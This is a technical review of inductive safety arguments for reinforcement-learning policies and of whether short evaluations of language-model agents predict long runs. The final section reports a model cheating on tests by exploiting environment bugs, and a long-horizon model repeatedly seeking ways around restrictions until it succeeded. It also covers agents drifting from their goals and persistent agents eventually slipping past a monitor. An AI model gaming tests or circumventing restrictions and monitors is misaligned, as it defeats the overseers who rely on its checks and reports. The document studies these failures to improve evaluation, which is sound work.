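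In the example of the braking car with reliable brakes, suppose the car earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends standing still, and γ = 0.9. A stopped car collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. A car at speed v stops after v steps, so its value is V = 10 · 0.9^v. The difference W = 10 − V is 9.58 at speed 30, 9.53 at speed 29, 1 at speed 1 and 0 at rest. W falls at every step until the car has stopped, which proves that the car eventually stops.

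Abate and colleagues' theorem covers random dynamics and a broad class of requirements on infinite runs, including safety and requirements that something happen again and again. But it assumes that the policy already meets the requirement with probability 1, so a policy with a 0.01% risk per step doesn't qualify. It also assumes a known invariant and a limit on the expected time to reach the rewarded states. The theorem therefore helps engineers decide where to look for a certificate, but they still have to check the one they find.

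That check may be difficult when V comes from a neural network. At speed 30, W falls by 0.047 in one step. At speed 300, it would fall by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a tiny error in V would hide that. A discount factor of 0.999 would increase the drop to 0.74, so designers can make the check easier by discounting less. Abate and colleagues tested their method on a small grid world with random movements, where they could calculate V by solving equations, and confirmed the results with a separate model checker. They expect the approach could scale to large and continuous systems, but their experiments covered only finite ones.

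### Policies that choose at random

Sometimes the randomness comes from the policy itself. Many learned policies assign each action a probability and sample from them. The usual formula for these probabilities, softmax, never gives an action a probability of exactly 0. A worst-case proof must then allow any sequence of actions, including one in which a car never brakes, so only a probabilistic guarantee is realistic.

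*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) shows how to compute such guarantees for a fixed number of steps. The method groups states into polyhedra and uses a solver to find the lowest and highest probability of each action within each group, splitting the group if the gap is too wide. It then follows the groups forward and, wherever a range of probabilities is possible, uses the probability that makes failure most likely, which gives an upper bound on the true risk.

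The table shows the lowest bound for each task. The horizons are typically the longest that the method could handle within three hours.

| Task | Steps | Bound on the risk of failure | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | 0 | 1 min |
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 5.7% | 69 min |

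Because these bounds are over-approximations, a high bound need not mean a dangerous policy. For the bouncing ball with a wide range of starts, one run with boxes gave a bound of 63%, while a run with octagons proved that the same task has no risk over 20 steps. The bound for cruise control may also be loose, but as it stands it is of little use over long horizons. Even if every 7-step segment ended in a permitted starting state, joining 100 of them would give a bound of 96% over 700 steps.

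## Does success on small tasks carry over to larger ones?

The proofs so far go from shorter runs to longer ones, but induction can also go from smaller tasks to larger ones. Research on this usually asks whether a policy "succeeds", which can mean several things. Suppose a robot has to cross a building site that has a pit in it:

- **Reaching the goal** means that the robot eventually arrives.
- **Acting optimally** means that it arrives in the fewest possible steps.
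- **Staying safe** means that it never enters the pit.

A robot that never moves is safe but doesn't reach its goal, and a robot that takes a long detour around a pit reaches the goal safely but not optimally. An optimal robot reaches the goal whenever it is reachable. If nothing can get out of the pit, the optimal robot also avoids the pit, because no route to the goal leads through it. But if the pit is shallow and the shortest route crosses it, the optimal robot will drive through. Optimality therefore implies safety only if unsafe states are ones the robot can't leave, and even then only until it reaches the goal.

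### From nearby goals to distant ones

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies policies that take both the current state and a goal as input. Such a policy has horizon generalization if being optimal for nearby goals makes it optimal for distant ones too. Myers and colleagues proved by induction over distance that policies with this property exist.

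In a deterministic world, the distance from one state to another is essentially the smallest number of steps needed to get there. It can depend on direction, since a robot can fall off a ledge in one step but may need many steps to climb back up. But it always obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the shortest route to a goal is never longer than a route through a waypoint. Mathematicians call this kind of distance a quasimetric.

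The inductive step relies on planning invariance. A policy is planning-invariant if it chooses the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way there. For example, if the best route from Paris to Marseille passes through Lyon, a driver going to Marseille should leave Paris by the same road as one going only to Lyon.

The theorem concerns a policy that always takes the action that brings it closest to the goal, as measured by a quasimetric. If this policy is optimal for every start and goal less than some distance c apart, it is optimal for every start and goal, however far apart. The proof doubles the distance again and again:

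1. Suppose the policy is optimal for all goals up to distance D, and take a goal up to 2D away.
2. A shortest route to this goal has a waypoint near its middle, at most D away from the start.
3. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint. This action is the start of a shortest route to the waypoint, and therefore also of a shortest route to the goal.
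4. After this action the goal is one step closer, and the same reasoning applies until the policy arrives.

If the policy is optimal up to 10 steps, ten doublings extend its optimality to 10,240 steps, and further doublings cover any distance. By the theorem, the policy therefore reaches every reachable goal, and it stays safe on the way if unsafe states are traps. An appendix extends the theorem to random dynamics.

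### What the induction over distance needs

The base case must hold everywhere. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, at most 40 other cells lie within 4 steps of any cell, so there are at most 400,000 nearby pairs to check, compared with about 100 million pairs in total. But leaving out one corner of the grid would leave a gap in the proof for every long route through it. The theorem by Myers and colleagues therefore extends a policy's competence to new combinations of start and goal only when the base case covers both.

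Planning invariance is harder to check than the base case because it is a claim about distant goals. Testing it pair by pair would take about as much work as testing the distant goals directly, so it has to follow from how the policy is built, for instance from a neural network whose distance estimates always obey the triangle inequality.

Even distance estimates that obey the triangle inequality and are perfect for nearby goals can fail to guide a policy to faraway ones. Suppose a network's estimates are correct up to 10 steps, and it estimates every longer distance as 10. If a goal is 50 steps away, every move leaves the estimate at 10, so the policy may go in any direction. The triangle inequality prevents a network from overestimating a long distance when it estimates the parts correctly, but not from underestimating it. The theorem avoids this problem because Myers and colleagues define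 the policy with the true optimal distance. But a policy that uses the true distance to every goal is already optimal, so the hard part in practice is learning distances that are also right for faraway goals.

Without planning invariance, the base case does not guarantee success over longer distances. To show this, Myers and colleagues start with a policy that is optimal for all goals up to H steps away. They then choose one start and goal that are H + 1 steps apart and give the policy a bad action for that pair. The new policy behaves identically to the old one on every task of up to H steps, so testing on those tasks cannot distinguish them. With H = 10, for example, a robot could reach every goal up to 10 steps away but drive into a wall and keep pushing against it when given a goal 11 steps away.

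A goal must also specify the complete state. If a braking car's goal is only a position, the car can reach the point 1 unit from the wall at speed 3, as the car that passed the 27-step check did, and crash on the next step.

Designers who can't establish planning invariance can supply the waypoints themselves. A separate planner divides a long route into short trips, so the policy receives only nearby goals. This makes the inductive step true by construction, provided the planner's map is right and each trip ends where the next is allowed to begin. Wang and Zhu's car, which shuttles between two positions, is safe for the same reason.

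### How much success survives each doubling?

Myers and colleagues expect real policies to have only partial horizon generalization. They measure it with η, the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance to the goal doubles.

They first tested a maze small enough to store a distance for every pair of cells. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each, which covered only 14% of all start–goal pairs, and estimated distances from these walks. They then replaced each estimate with the shortest total distance through any waypoint, and repeated this until the estimates stopped changing. A policy based on the resulting distances had near-perfect horizon generalization. The calculation is very similar to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest routes, so this result mostly confirms that short trips can contain enough information for long ones.

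With neural networks in the same maze, η depended on how the network represented distance. Networks that measure the straight-line distance between learned representations of the state and the goal had an η of about 0.5. CMD-1, a method whose network always obeys the triangle inequality, had an η of about 0.8. Policies with a higher η also tended to benefit less from waypoints, which fits the theory. The exception was a policy that moves at random. Waypoints make no difference to it, so it is perfectly planning-invariant, but it often fails to reach even nearby goals and therefore lacks the base case.

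The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", on goals up to 10 metres away. Some methods partly succeeded at greater distances, but none generalized perfectly. CMD-1 again had a higher η than a standard method in a larger maze for the ant and with a simulated humanoid. Those tests extended to 50 metres, five times the training distance.

Even if η is high, the success rate is low after many doublings. The table assumes that η stays constant and that the policy always succeeds at the original distance. For comparison, the last column shows a policy with an independent 1% chance of failure on every stretch of the original length.

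| Doublings | Distance | η = 0.5 | η = 0.8 | 1% risk per stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 64% | 96% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 33% | 72% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 11% | 0.003% |

The policy in the last column looks by far the best over the first few doublings and is the worst after ten. Doubling the distance squares its success rate, so it keeps 99% of that rate at the first doubling but only 0.6% at the tenth. An η measured over two or three doublings therefore can't be extrapolated unless there is reason to expect it to stay constant.

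Myers and colleagues summarize a policy's performance with its "reach", which adds up its success rates over all distances. A policy that succeeds only at the original distance has a reach of 1. Each doubling adds a range of distances twice as long as the last, so if η is at least 0.5, the longer range makes up for the lower success rate and the reach is infinite. With η = 0.1, the reach is only 1.125.

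Reach is a reasonable measure if failures do no harm, as when a robot that gets lost can try again. It is unsuitable for measuring safety because it adds up successes and subtracts nothing for failures. With η = 0.8, the reach is infinite, yet the policy fails 89% of the time after ten doublings, which would be unsafe if the failures were crashes. Keeping the total risk below 1% over ten doublings would require an η of about 0.999. Over unlimited doublings, η would have to approach 1 quickly enough to keep the total risk small. The experiments can't provide a crash rate either, because they measured only arrival, so a humanoid that falls over counts the same as one that wanders off.

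### Families of tasks that change by a rule

A larger task doesn't always have a more distant goal. In *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024) studied inductive task families, which are sequences of tasks generated from a base task by two fixed rules. One rule updates the places or conditions the task refers to, and the other updates the starting states. In one example, a two-jointed robot arm moves a tower of eight blocks. Each task is to take the top block from the old tower and put it on the new one, so the pick-up point is one block lower each time and the drop-off point is one block higher.

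Subramanian and colleagues hypothesize that if tasks change by a rule, suitable policies may too. Their method, GenRL, trains a neural network for the base task and learns how to turn each task's network into the next task's. In the experiments, it did this by multiplying each parameter by a learned number and adding another. After training on the top four blocks, GenRL could also move the remaining four, although the arm had to follow quite different paths.

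GenRL also did well on some navigation tasks. In one family, the starting point moved sideways from task to task while the goal and an obstacle stayed in place. GenRL solved all ten training tasks and ten unseen ones, while no other method solved more than one unseen task. But in another family, where the start and goal moved together, PSMP, which uses one policy for all tasks, solved eight unseen tasks and GenRL only four. The tasks in this second family are almost identical apart from their position, so they require little adaptation.

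These results don't guarantee success on later tasks. Applying the same update repeatedly can make a network's parameters grow exponentially. If a parameter grows by 5% with each task, it is 1.6 times as large after 10 tasks and 11.5 times as large after 50. An update that works well for the first few tasks may therefore produce a useless network later.

The right policy can also change abruptly. In another family of tasks, a robot must pass through one of two gates to reach the goal, and its starting point moves to the right with each task. It should use the left gate up to task 4 and the right gate from task 5. GenRL learns a condition, "the task number is at most 4", that selects the gate. It can learn this only if its training includes tasks on both sides of the change, because the change can't be predicted from tasks 0 to 4. Like a mode switch in time, the change of gate divides the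 cases into groups, and each group needs its own base case.

The word "inductive" describes how the tasks are generated. Subramanian and colleagues did not prove that success on one task implies success on the next, and they leave theoretical guarantees to future work. They also count a task as solved if more than 90% of 1,000 runs succeed, so a policy could hit the obstacle in 99 runs and still pass. The experiments show only that the policy usually reaches its goal on the tasks tested.

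More training tasks would provide more evidence, but can make GenRL's training unstable. In the doctoral thesis plan *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Subramanian writes that the rewards from different tasks become noisy and conflict with each other. A newer version of the method first trains a separate policy for each training task and then fits the update rule to these policies.

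### Certificates for a family of tasks

A certificate could in principle supply the missing proof. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, define a certificate of correct generalization for tasks in which a policy has to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. The dynamics are deterministic, and unsafe states are traps. The certificate is a function C of the state and the task number i, together with a set of demonstration runs for some of the tasks. It has to meet these conditions:

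- C is at least 0 at every safe state in the demonstrations.
- Within each demonstration, C falls by more than a fixed amount εᵢ at every step until the goal, without going below 0.
- C is higher at the goal of each task than at the start of the next task.
- C is negative at every unsafe state.

(The formula for the third condition compares the goals of the two tasks instead, but the explanation and the training procedure use the version given here.)

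If such a function exists, every demonstration reaches its goal safely, though not necessarily optimally. As with Mandal and colleagues' docking spacecraft, C can't fall forever, so the run must reach the goal. The run also can't enter an unsafe state on the way, because C would be negative there.

However, the theorem covers only the demonstrations. Its proof doesn't use the condition that connects one task to the next, so it doesn't show that success on task 4 leads to success on task 5. A guarantee for unseen tasks would require a proof that C keeps falling, and stays at or above 0, in every state the policy can reach on those tasks. Instead of proving this, Subramanian and colleagues train a neural network to approximate C on the demonstrations, run a policy on new tasks, and count how often the policy violates the conditions.

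The experiments used a simulated car and two robot arms, with a range of learning methods. The car had 5 training tasks and 15 unseen ones, and the arms had 4 training tasks and 6 unseen ones. Policies with a lower percentage of violations generally solved more of the unseen tasks. Most methods did badly when there were obstacles, and some runs had more than 90% violations.

For tasks with obstacles, this correlation partly results from how violations are counted. Every step after a collision counts as a violation, so a policy that crashes 10 steps into a 100-step run has about 90% violations regardless of the values of C. Counting violations also requires running the policy on the unseen tasks, and those runs already show whether it succeeds. The certificate is more useful for diagnosis, because it can show where in a run the policy stopped making progress. Subramanian hopes to use such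 violations as counterexamples during training, as other researchers do when they alternate between a learner and a verifier.

### Proving a learned rule for every size

Generalized planning is the search for a single policy that solves every problem of a given kind, whatever its size. In *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021) learned such policies from small examples and then proved them correct for problems of any size. Their tool, D2L, generates hundreds of features that describe a state, such as the number of blocks above a certain block. It then searches for the simplest features from which it can build rules that solve the examples.

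One of the problems is to clear a block x, which may have other blocks on top of it, using a gripper that holds one block at a time. From a single example with five blocks, D2L took six seconds to learn a policy with three features: whether x is clear, whether the gripper is holding a block, and the number n of blocks above x. Until x is clear, the policy follows these rules:

- If the gripper is empty, pick up a block from above x.
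- If the gripper is holding a block and there are still blocks above x, put the held block down anywhere except above x.
- If the gripper is holding x itself, put x down.

Let H be 1 if the gripper is holding a block and 0 if it is empty. With three blocks on top of x, the policy does the following:

| Step | Blocks above x (n) | H | 2n + H | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | pick up |
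| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | put down |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | pick up |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | put down |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | pick up |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none, x is clear |

To prove that the policy works for any number of blocks, Francès and colleagues show that it is complete and descending. A policy is complete if its rules allow at least one action in every non-goal state from which the goal is reachable. This policy is complete because the gripper can always put a held block on the table, and if the gripper is empty and x isn't clear, it can pick up the topmost block above x.

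Descending means that every action the rules allow reduces some quantity that can't fall forever. Francès and colleagues compare n first and use H to break ties, but the single number 2n + H also works for this problem. Picking up a block reduces n by 1 and raises H by 1, and putting one down reduces H by 1, so 2n + H falls by 1 each time. It can't be negative, so the number of steps the policy takes to clear x is at most the starting value of 2n + H. With a million blocks above x and an empty gripper, that is two million steps.

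The proof is by induction on 2n + H. If the value is 0, the gripper is empty and there is nothing above x, so x is already clear. If the value is higher, each action leads to a state with a lower value, and we have already proved that the policy succeeds from such states.

The five-block example from which D2L learned the rules only suggested what to prove. It isn't the base case of this proof, and success on it doesn't imply success on larger problems. For example, a program that removes at most four blocks would clear x in every five-block problem, since at most four blocks can be above x. It would fail with five blocks above x, just as a policy that is optimal up to H steps can fail at H + 1.

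A small change to the rules can also break the proof. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) considers a gripper that may put a block down anywhere, including above x. The gripper could then pick up the same block and put it back forever, and 2n + H would fall by 1 each time it picked the block up and rise by 1 each time it put the block back.

Their newer method can rule out such loops from the form of the rules alone. In the original policy, no rule increases n, so n can change only a finite number of times. Between two changes of n, the gripper can put a block down but can't pick one up, so H can't keep changing either. A computer can check this quickly, and the result holds for towers of every size. The method also learns from much larger examples, with millions of states.

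### Dead ends and the limits of the model

A policy that always has an action available and never loops can still get stuck in a dead end, a state from which the goal is no longer reachable. There are no dead ends in clearing a block, but there are in Spanner, another of Francès and colleagues' problems. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners on the way, and uses them to tighten nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once, so if the worker leaves a needed one behind, the problem can no longer be solved.

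A policy can be complete and descending and still fail. One such policy walks the worker straight to the end of the corridor and then tightens nuts with whatever spanners the worker has. It is complete because it allows an action whenever the problem is still solvable, and descending because every action reduces either the remaining distance or the number of loose nuts. But a worker who starts with no spanners arrives with none, so cannot tighten any nuts. Francès and colleagues' theorem that complete and descending policies succeed therefore needs another condition if there are dead ends. Bonet and Geffner include that condition in their result, which shows that a policy solves a class of problems exactly when it always has an action available, never loops and never reaches a dead end. They call this last property "safe".

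The policy that D2L learned for Spanner meets this condition. It lets the worker move on only from an empty location, so the worker never leaves a spanner behind. "No spanners behind the worker" is therefore an inductive invariant for corridors of any length. D2L learned the policy from three examples, and the policy solved all 30 problems from a planning competition.

"Safe" in this sense may not cover everything a designer considers unsafe. A robot that breaks a vase on the way to its goal hasn't reached a dead end, because it can still complete the task. Designers can include such harms by treating every unsafe state as a dead end. The proof would then show that the policy reaches the goal and avoids those states, but not that it is optimal. Francès and colleagues deliberately don't require optimality, because many kinds of problem have no compact general policy that is optimal. During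 training, they accept policies that take up to twice as many steps as necessary.

These proofs depend on readable rules with a clear meaning. Bonet and Geffner describe policies learned with deep networks as opaque and say that they usually don't generalize as well. A neural network might clear towers of every size tested, but the same proof would apply only if someone showed that the network's actions always follow the rules. Otherwise the designers would have to deploy the rules instead of the network, as with the simple programs of Zhu and colleagues.

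The newer method ensures that the learned rules can't loop, whatever the size of the problem, but it checks for missing actions and dead ends only on the training examples. Bonet and Geffner note that the learned policy isn't guaranteed to generalize correctly, though people can establish that it does by analysing it by hand.

Finally, the model must describe large problems as accurately as small ones. In the block model, towers never topple and the gripper can reach any height, so the proof covers a million blocks. A real robot might clear every tower of five blocks but knock over a tower of fifty. Extra actions can also invalidate the proof. Francès and colleagues point out that if the worker in Spanner could choose to wait, the learned rules would let it wait in an empty location. The worker would still never leave a spanner behind, but it could stay in the corridor forever without tightening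 any nuts.

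## Can short evaluations of language-model agents vouch for long runs?

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools such as a terminal or a web browser. At each step, the model reads its context (its instructions and a record of the run so far) and writes an action. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the context. The language model is the policy, and the closed loop also includes the files, websites and people that its actions affect. Developers usually test agents on tasks that would take a person minutes or hours, but some agents then work on their own for days.

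### The missing premises

An inductive proof needs a state that determines what can happen next, a model of the possible next states, and checks that cover every case. None of these conditions holds for language-model agents.

The first problem is the agent's state, which includes its context, files and stored notes. The context grows at every step until the agent has to drop or summarise older parts, so a run practically never returns to an earlier state and no useful completeness threshold exists. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 10^500,000 possible contexts of 100,000 tokens. A short test starts with a nearly empty context and ends before the context gets long, so it never visits the states that make up most of a long run.

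The step condition also requires a list of everything that can happen after an action. Two equations supplied this list for the braking car. Nobody can write such equations for a website that its owner may change tomorrow, or for a colleague's reply to an email. Without them, a verifier can't compute reachable states and a shield can't simulate its backup.

Developers therefore test the agent by running it. Each run follows only one path, so the results bound the average risk on similar tasks but don't establish the base case for every starting point or the inductive step. To draw conclusions about longer runs, developers have to assume how risk changes with length.

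### The half-life hypothesis

The simplest rule is that the risk stays constant. The best data for testing it come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models by giving people and agents the same tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours can't necessarily work alone for 12 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

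Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This would be true if a task consisted of many small subtasks, all of which the agent had to pass. The 50% horizon T₅₀ is then a half-life, and the success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T₅₀). Setting this to 0.8 gives

T₈₀ = T₅₀ · ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 · T₅₀

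The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, METR | Ratio of METR's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older task suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer task suite | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

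Ord had data on only the first of these models, and its ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, reports that 80% horizons are generally 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. For the two newer models, they are about 10 times shorter.

Part of this gap comes from how METR fits its curves. METR's note on the measure's limits (2026) explains that a curve with only two parameters can't fit high and low success rates separately. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In a later analysis, METR (2026) counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, a ratio of more than 0.2. A separate correction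 for errors in the human times gave 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. Both ratios are well below 0.322, but the uncertainty is large. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval of the 50% horizon alone runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve, in which a parameter κ determines how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is lower and rises if κ is higher. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates convinced Ord to give up the assumption of constant risk, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

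If the risk of failure falls during a task, a model with a given 50% horizon will do better on tasks longer than that horizon, but worse on shorter ones, than it would with a constant risk. Suppose the 50% horizon is 12 hours. With a constant risk, the model would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. With a falling risk (κ = 0.6), it would reach 99% only on tasks of 37 seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Many safety requirements are much stricter than 99%, and METR estimates that measuring even a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

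### What the curve can't distinguish

A falling curve doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord's first paper already raised another possibility in a footnote, which is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes:

| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
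|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 min | 61% | 99.5% | 80% |
| 49 min | 3% | 97% | 50% |
| 100 min | 0.1% | 93% | 47% |

The 80% horizon is only 0.15 times the 50% horizon, even though the risk is constant within each task. Beyond 49 minutes the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so the average success rate can only fall slowly.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had varying results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, six runs would all have succeeded on only 1 task in 64.

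Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's, however precisely measured, can't rule out a risk that rises within each task. Repeated runs provide more information. If the risk is constant within a task, passing a 30-minute task twice is as likely as passing a 60-minute task once, because the agent faces the same total risk. If the risk rises during a task, passing the 30-minute task twice is more likely than passing the 60-minute task once, because the second half hour of the longer task is riskier than a repeat of the first.

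For the leading models, Zhao's median estimates of that equivalent task's length are about 43 minutes on METR's newer suite and 39 minutes on the older one. This suggests a rising risk, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord inferred. But when Zhao used only the newer-suite tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty.

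Even a clear result could mean either that an agent becomes less reliable as it goes on or that long tasks are harder for it than their human times suggest. METR's data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because they don't include the same task at different lengths. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on longer and longer portions of the same task, and inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

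### Success and safety

All these curves measure success, but an agent can fail without doing harm or succeed by breaking the rules. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's 50% horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. A longer horizon may therefore partly reflect more cheating, which a safety evaluation should catch.

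Newer capability tests don't fill this gap. METR (2026) states that its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest results on public models. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. This result is evidence of what agents can do, but a bad design would count as a failure whether it was harmless or harmful.

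### How agents change during a run

Experiments that examine what happens during a run bear more directly on the inductive step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry out the steps and failures couldn't come from bad planning.

Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. But they found that errors aren't independent, because a model is more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They call this effect self-conditioning.

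A short test can miss this effect. Suppose an agent makes an error on 0.1% of steps while its context is free of errors, and on 1% after its first error. In a 20-step test, it makes 0.022 errors on average, compared with 0.020 if the rate stayed at 0.1%. Developers would need a very large number of tests to notice the difference. Over 1,000 steps, it makes 4.3 errors on average instead of 1. Errors compound in much the same way in imitation learning.

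Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reason before answering were less affected. Developers can measure the effect by starting short tests from contexts that already contain errors. These tests check the inductive step directly, but only on a sample of contexts.

Failures may also become less repeatable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. They call the share due to variance error-incoherence. For example, if the correct answer is 0, an agent that always answers 2 and an agent that answers 2 or −2 at random both have a mean squared error of 4, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. In every task and leading model the researchers measured, failures became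 more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment.

Developers can find a failure in one run and reproduce it if it is mostly bias. A failure that is mostly variance may not recur in the next run, so they need many long runs to estimate how often it happens. Error-incoherence doesn't measure the failure rate, so an agent can fail less often and still have a larger share of random failures.

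An agent may also gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving agents competing goals, or one goal as a means to another, and comparing their choices with a neutral baseline. Suppose an agent is told to reduce a company's emissions but must first earn the money to do so. After a long series of profitable trades, its context consists mostly of examples of seeking profit, and it may continue the pattern.

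Every agent in the study drifted more when it had to adapt over a long run and faced pressure to abandon its goal, though some kept to their goals much better than others. Further experiments suggested that agents become more inclined to repeat patterns as their context grows. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), continues this work on pressure from the context and cites Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents manage a vending machine. Even capable models can fail catastrophically in Vending-Bench runs of more than 20 million tokens.

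An agent's context, like the memory of a recurrent policy, can change how the agent responds to the same files and instruction. An evaluation that varies the task but always starts with a fresh context misses the effect of context built up over a long run.

### Failures that appeared only in long use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. The model had gone through OpenAI's existing evaluations, but in limited internal use it did things those evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

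Earlier models had usually stopped when they ran into a restriction. The new one often kept looking for a way around it, and in one case found one after about an hour. A half-hour test of the same situation would have recorded no violation. OpenAI also found that a series of actions could each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved. A run can therefore do harm even if every action in it satisfies a safety property defined on single actions.

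OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and concluded that evaluations should match the situations and run lengths of actual use. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. A new monitor reviews the whole run so far and can pause the run and alert the user.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI's account shows that short evaluations can miss serious problems, but not how often, because it doesn't give failure rates or the number of runs. Several weeks without serious circumvention is also weak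 evidence about rare failures.

### What would justify extrapolating

The best argument for trusting longer runs is that agents can correct their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than an older model, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. A constant risk of failure would halve their success rate with each additional 1.5 hours, leaving 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which doesn't follow from his formula.) Their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%, which may show how much correcting mistakes can help, though Ord notes that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

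Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1 step in 100 and repairs 99% of its mistakes before they do harm. It then does harm about once in 10,000 steps instead of once in 100. To apply this rate to a long run, developers would have to show that the agent still repairs 99% of its mistakes when its context is long and full of errors. They would also have to show that the mistakes can be repaired, since an agent can't unsend an email or restore a database that has no backup.

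Developers can also reset the agent by starting each subtask with a fresh context and a short summary of the work so far. This removes most earlier errors from the context, which should reduce self-conditioning and drift. But the files, the summary and the outside world aren't reset. As with any chain of episodes, each subtask must end in a state from which the next one is safe, and a misleading summary or a half-finished change to a program can make that state unsafe. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they don't depend on each other. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Resets are easiest to justify when the subtasks are independent, like the maths problems.

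A monitor that checks intermediate states works like a shield, but without an accurate simulation it can miss problems. If it stops 99% of attempts to get round a restriction and an agent makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The chance is higher if the agent learns from its failed attempts. Developers would therefore have to measure how often the monitor fails against a persistent agent over a whole run. Pausing the agent must also be safe, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

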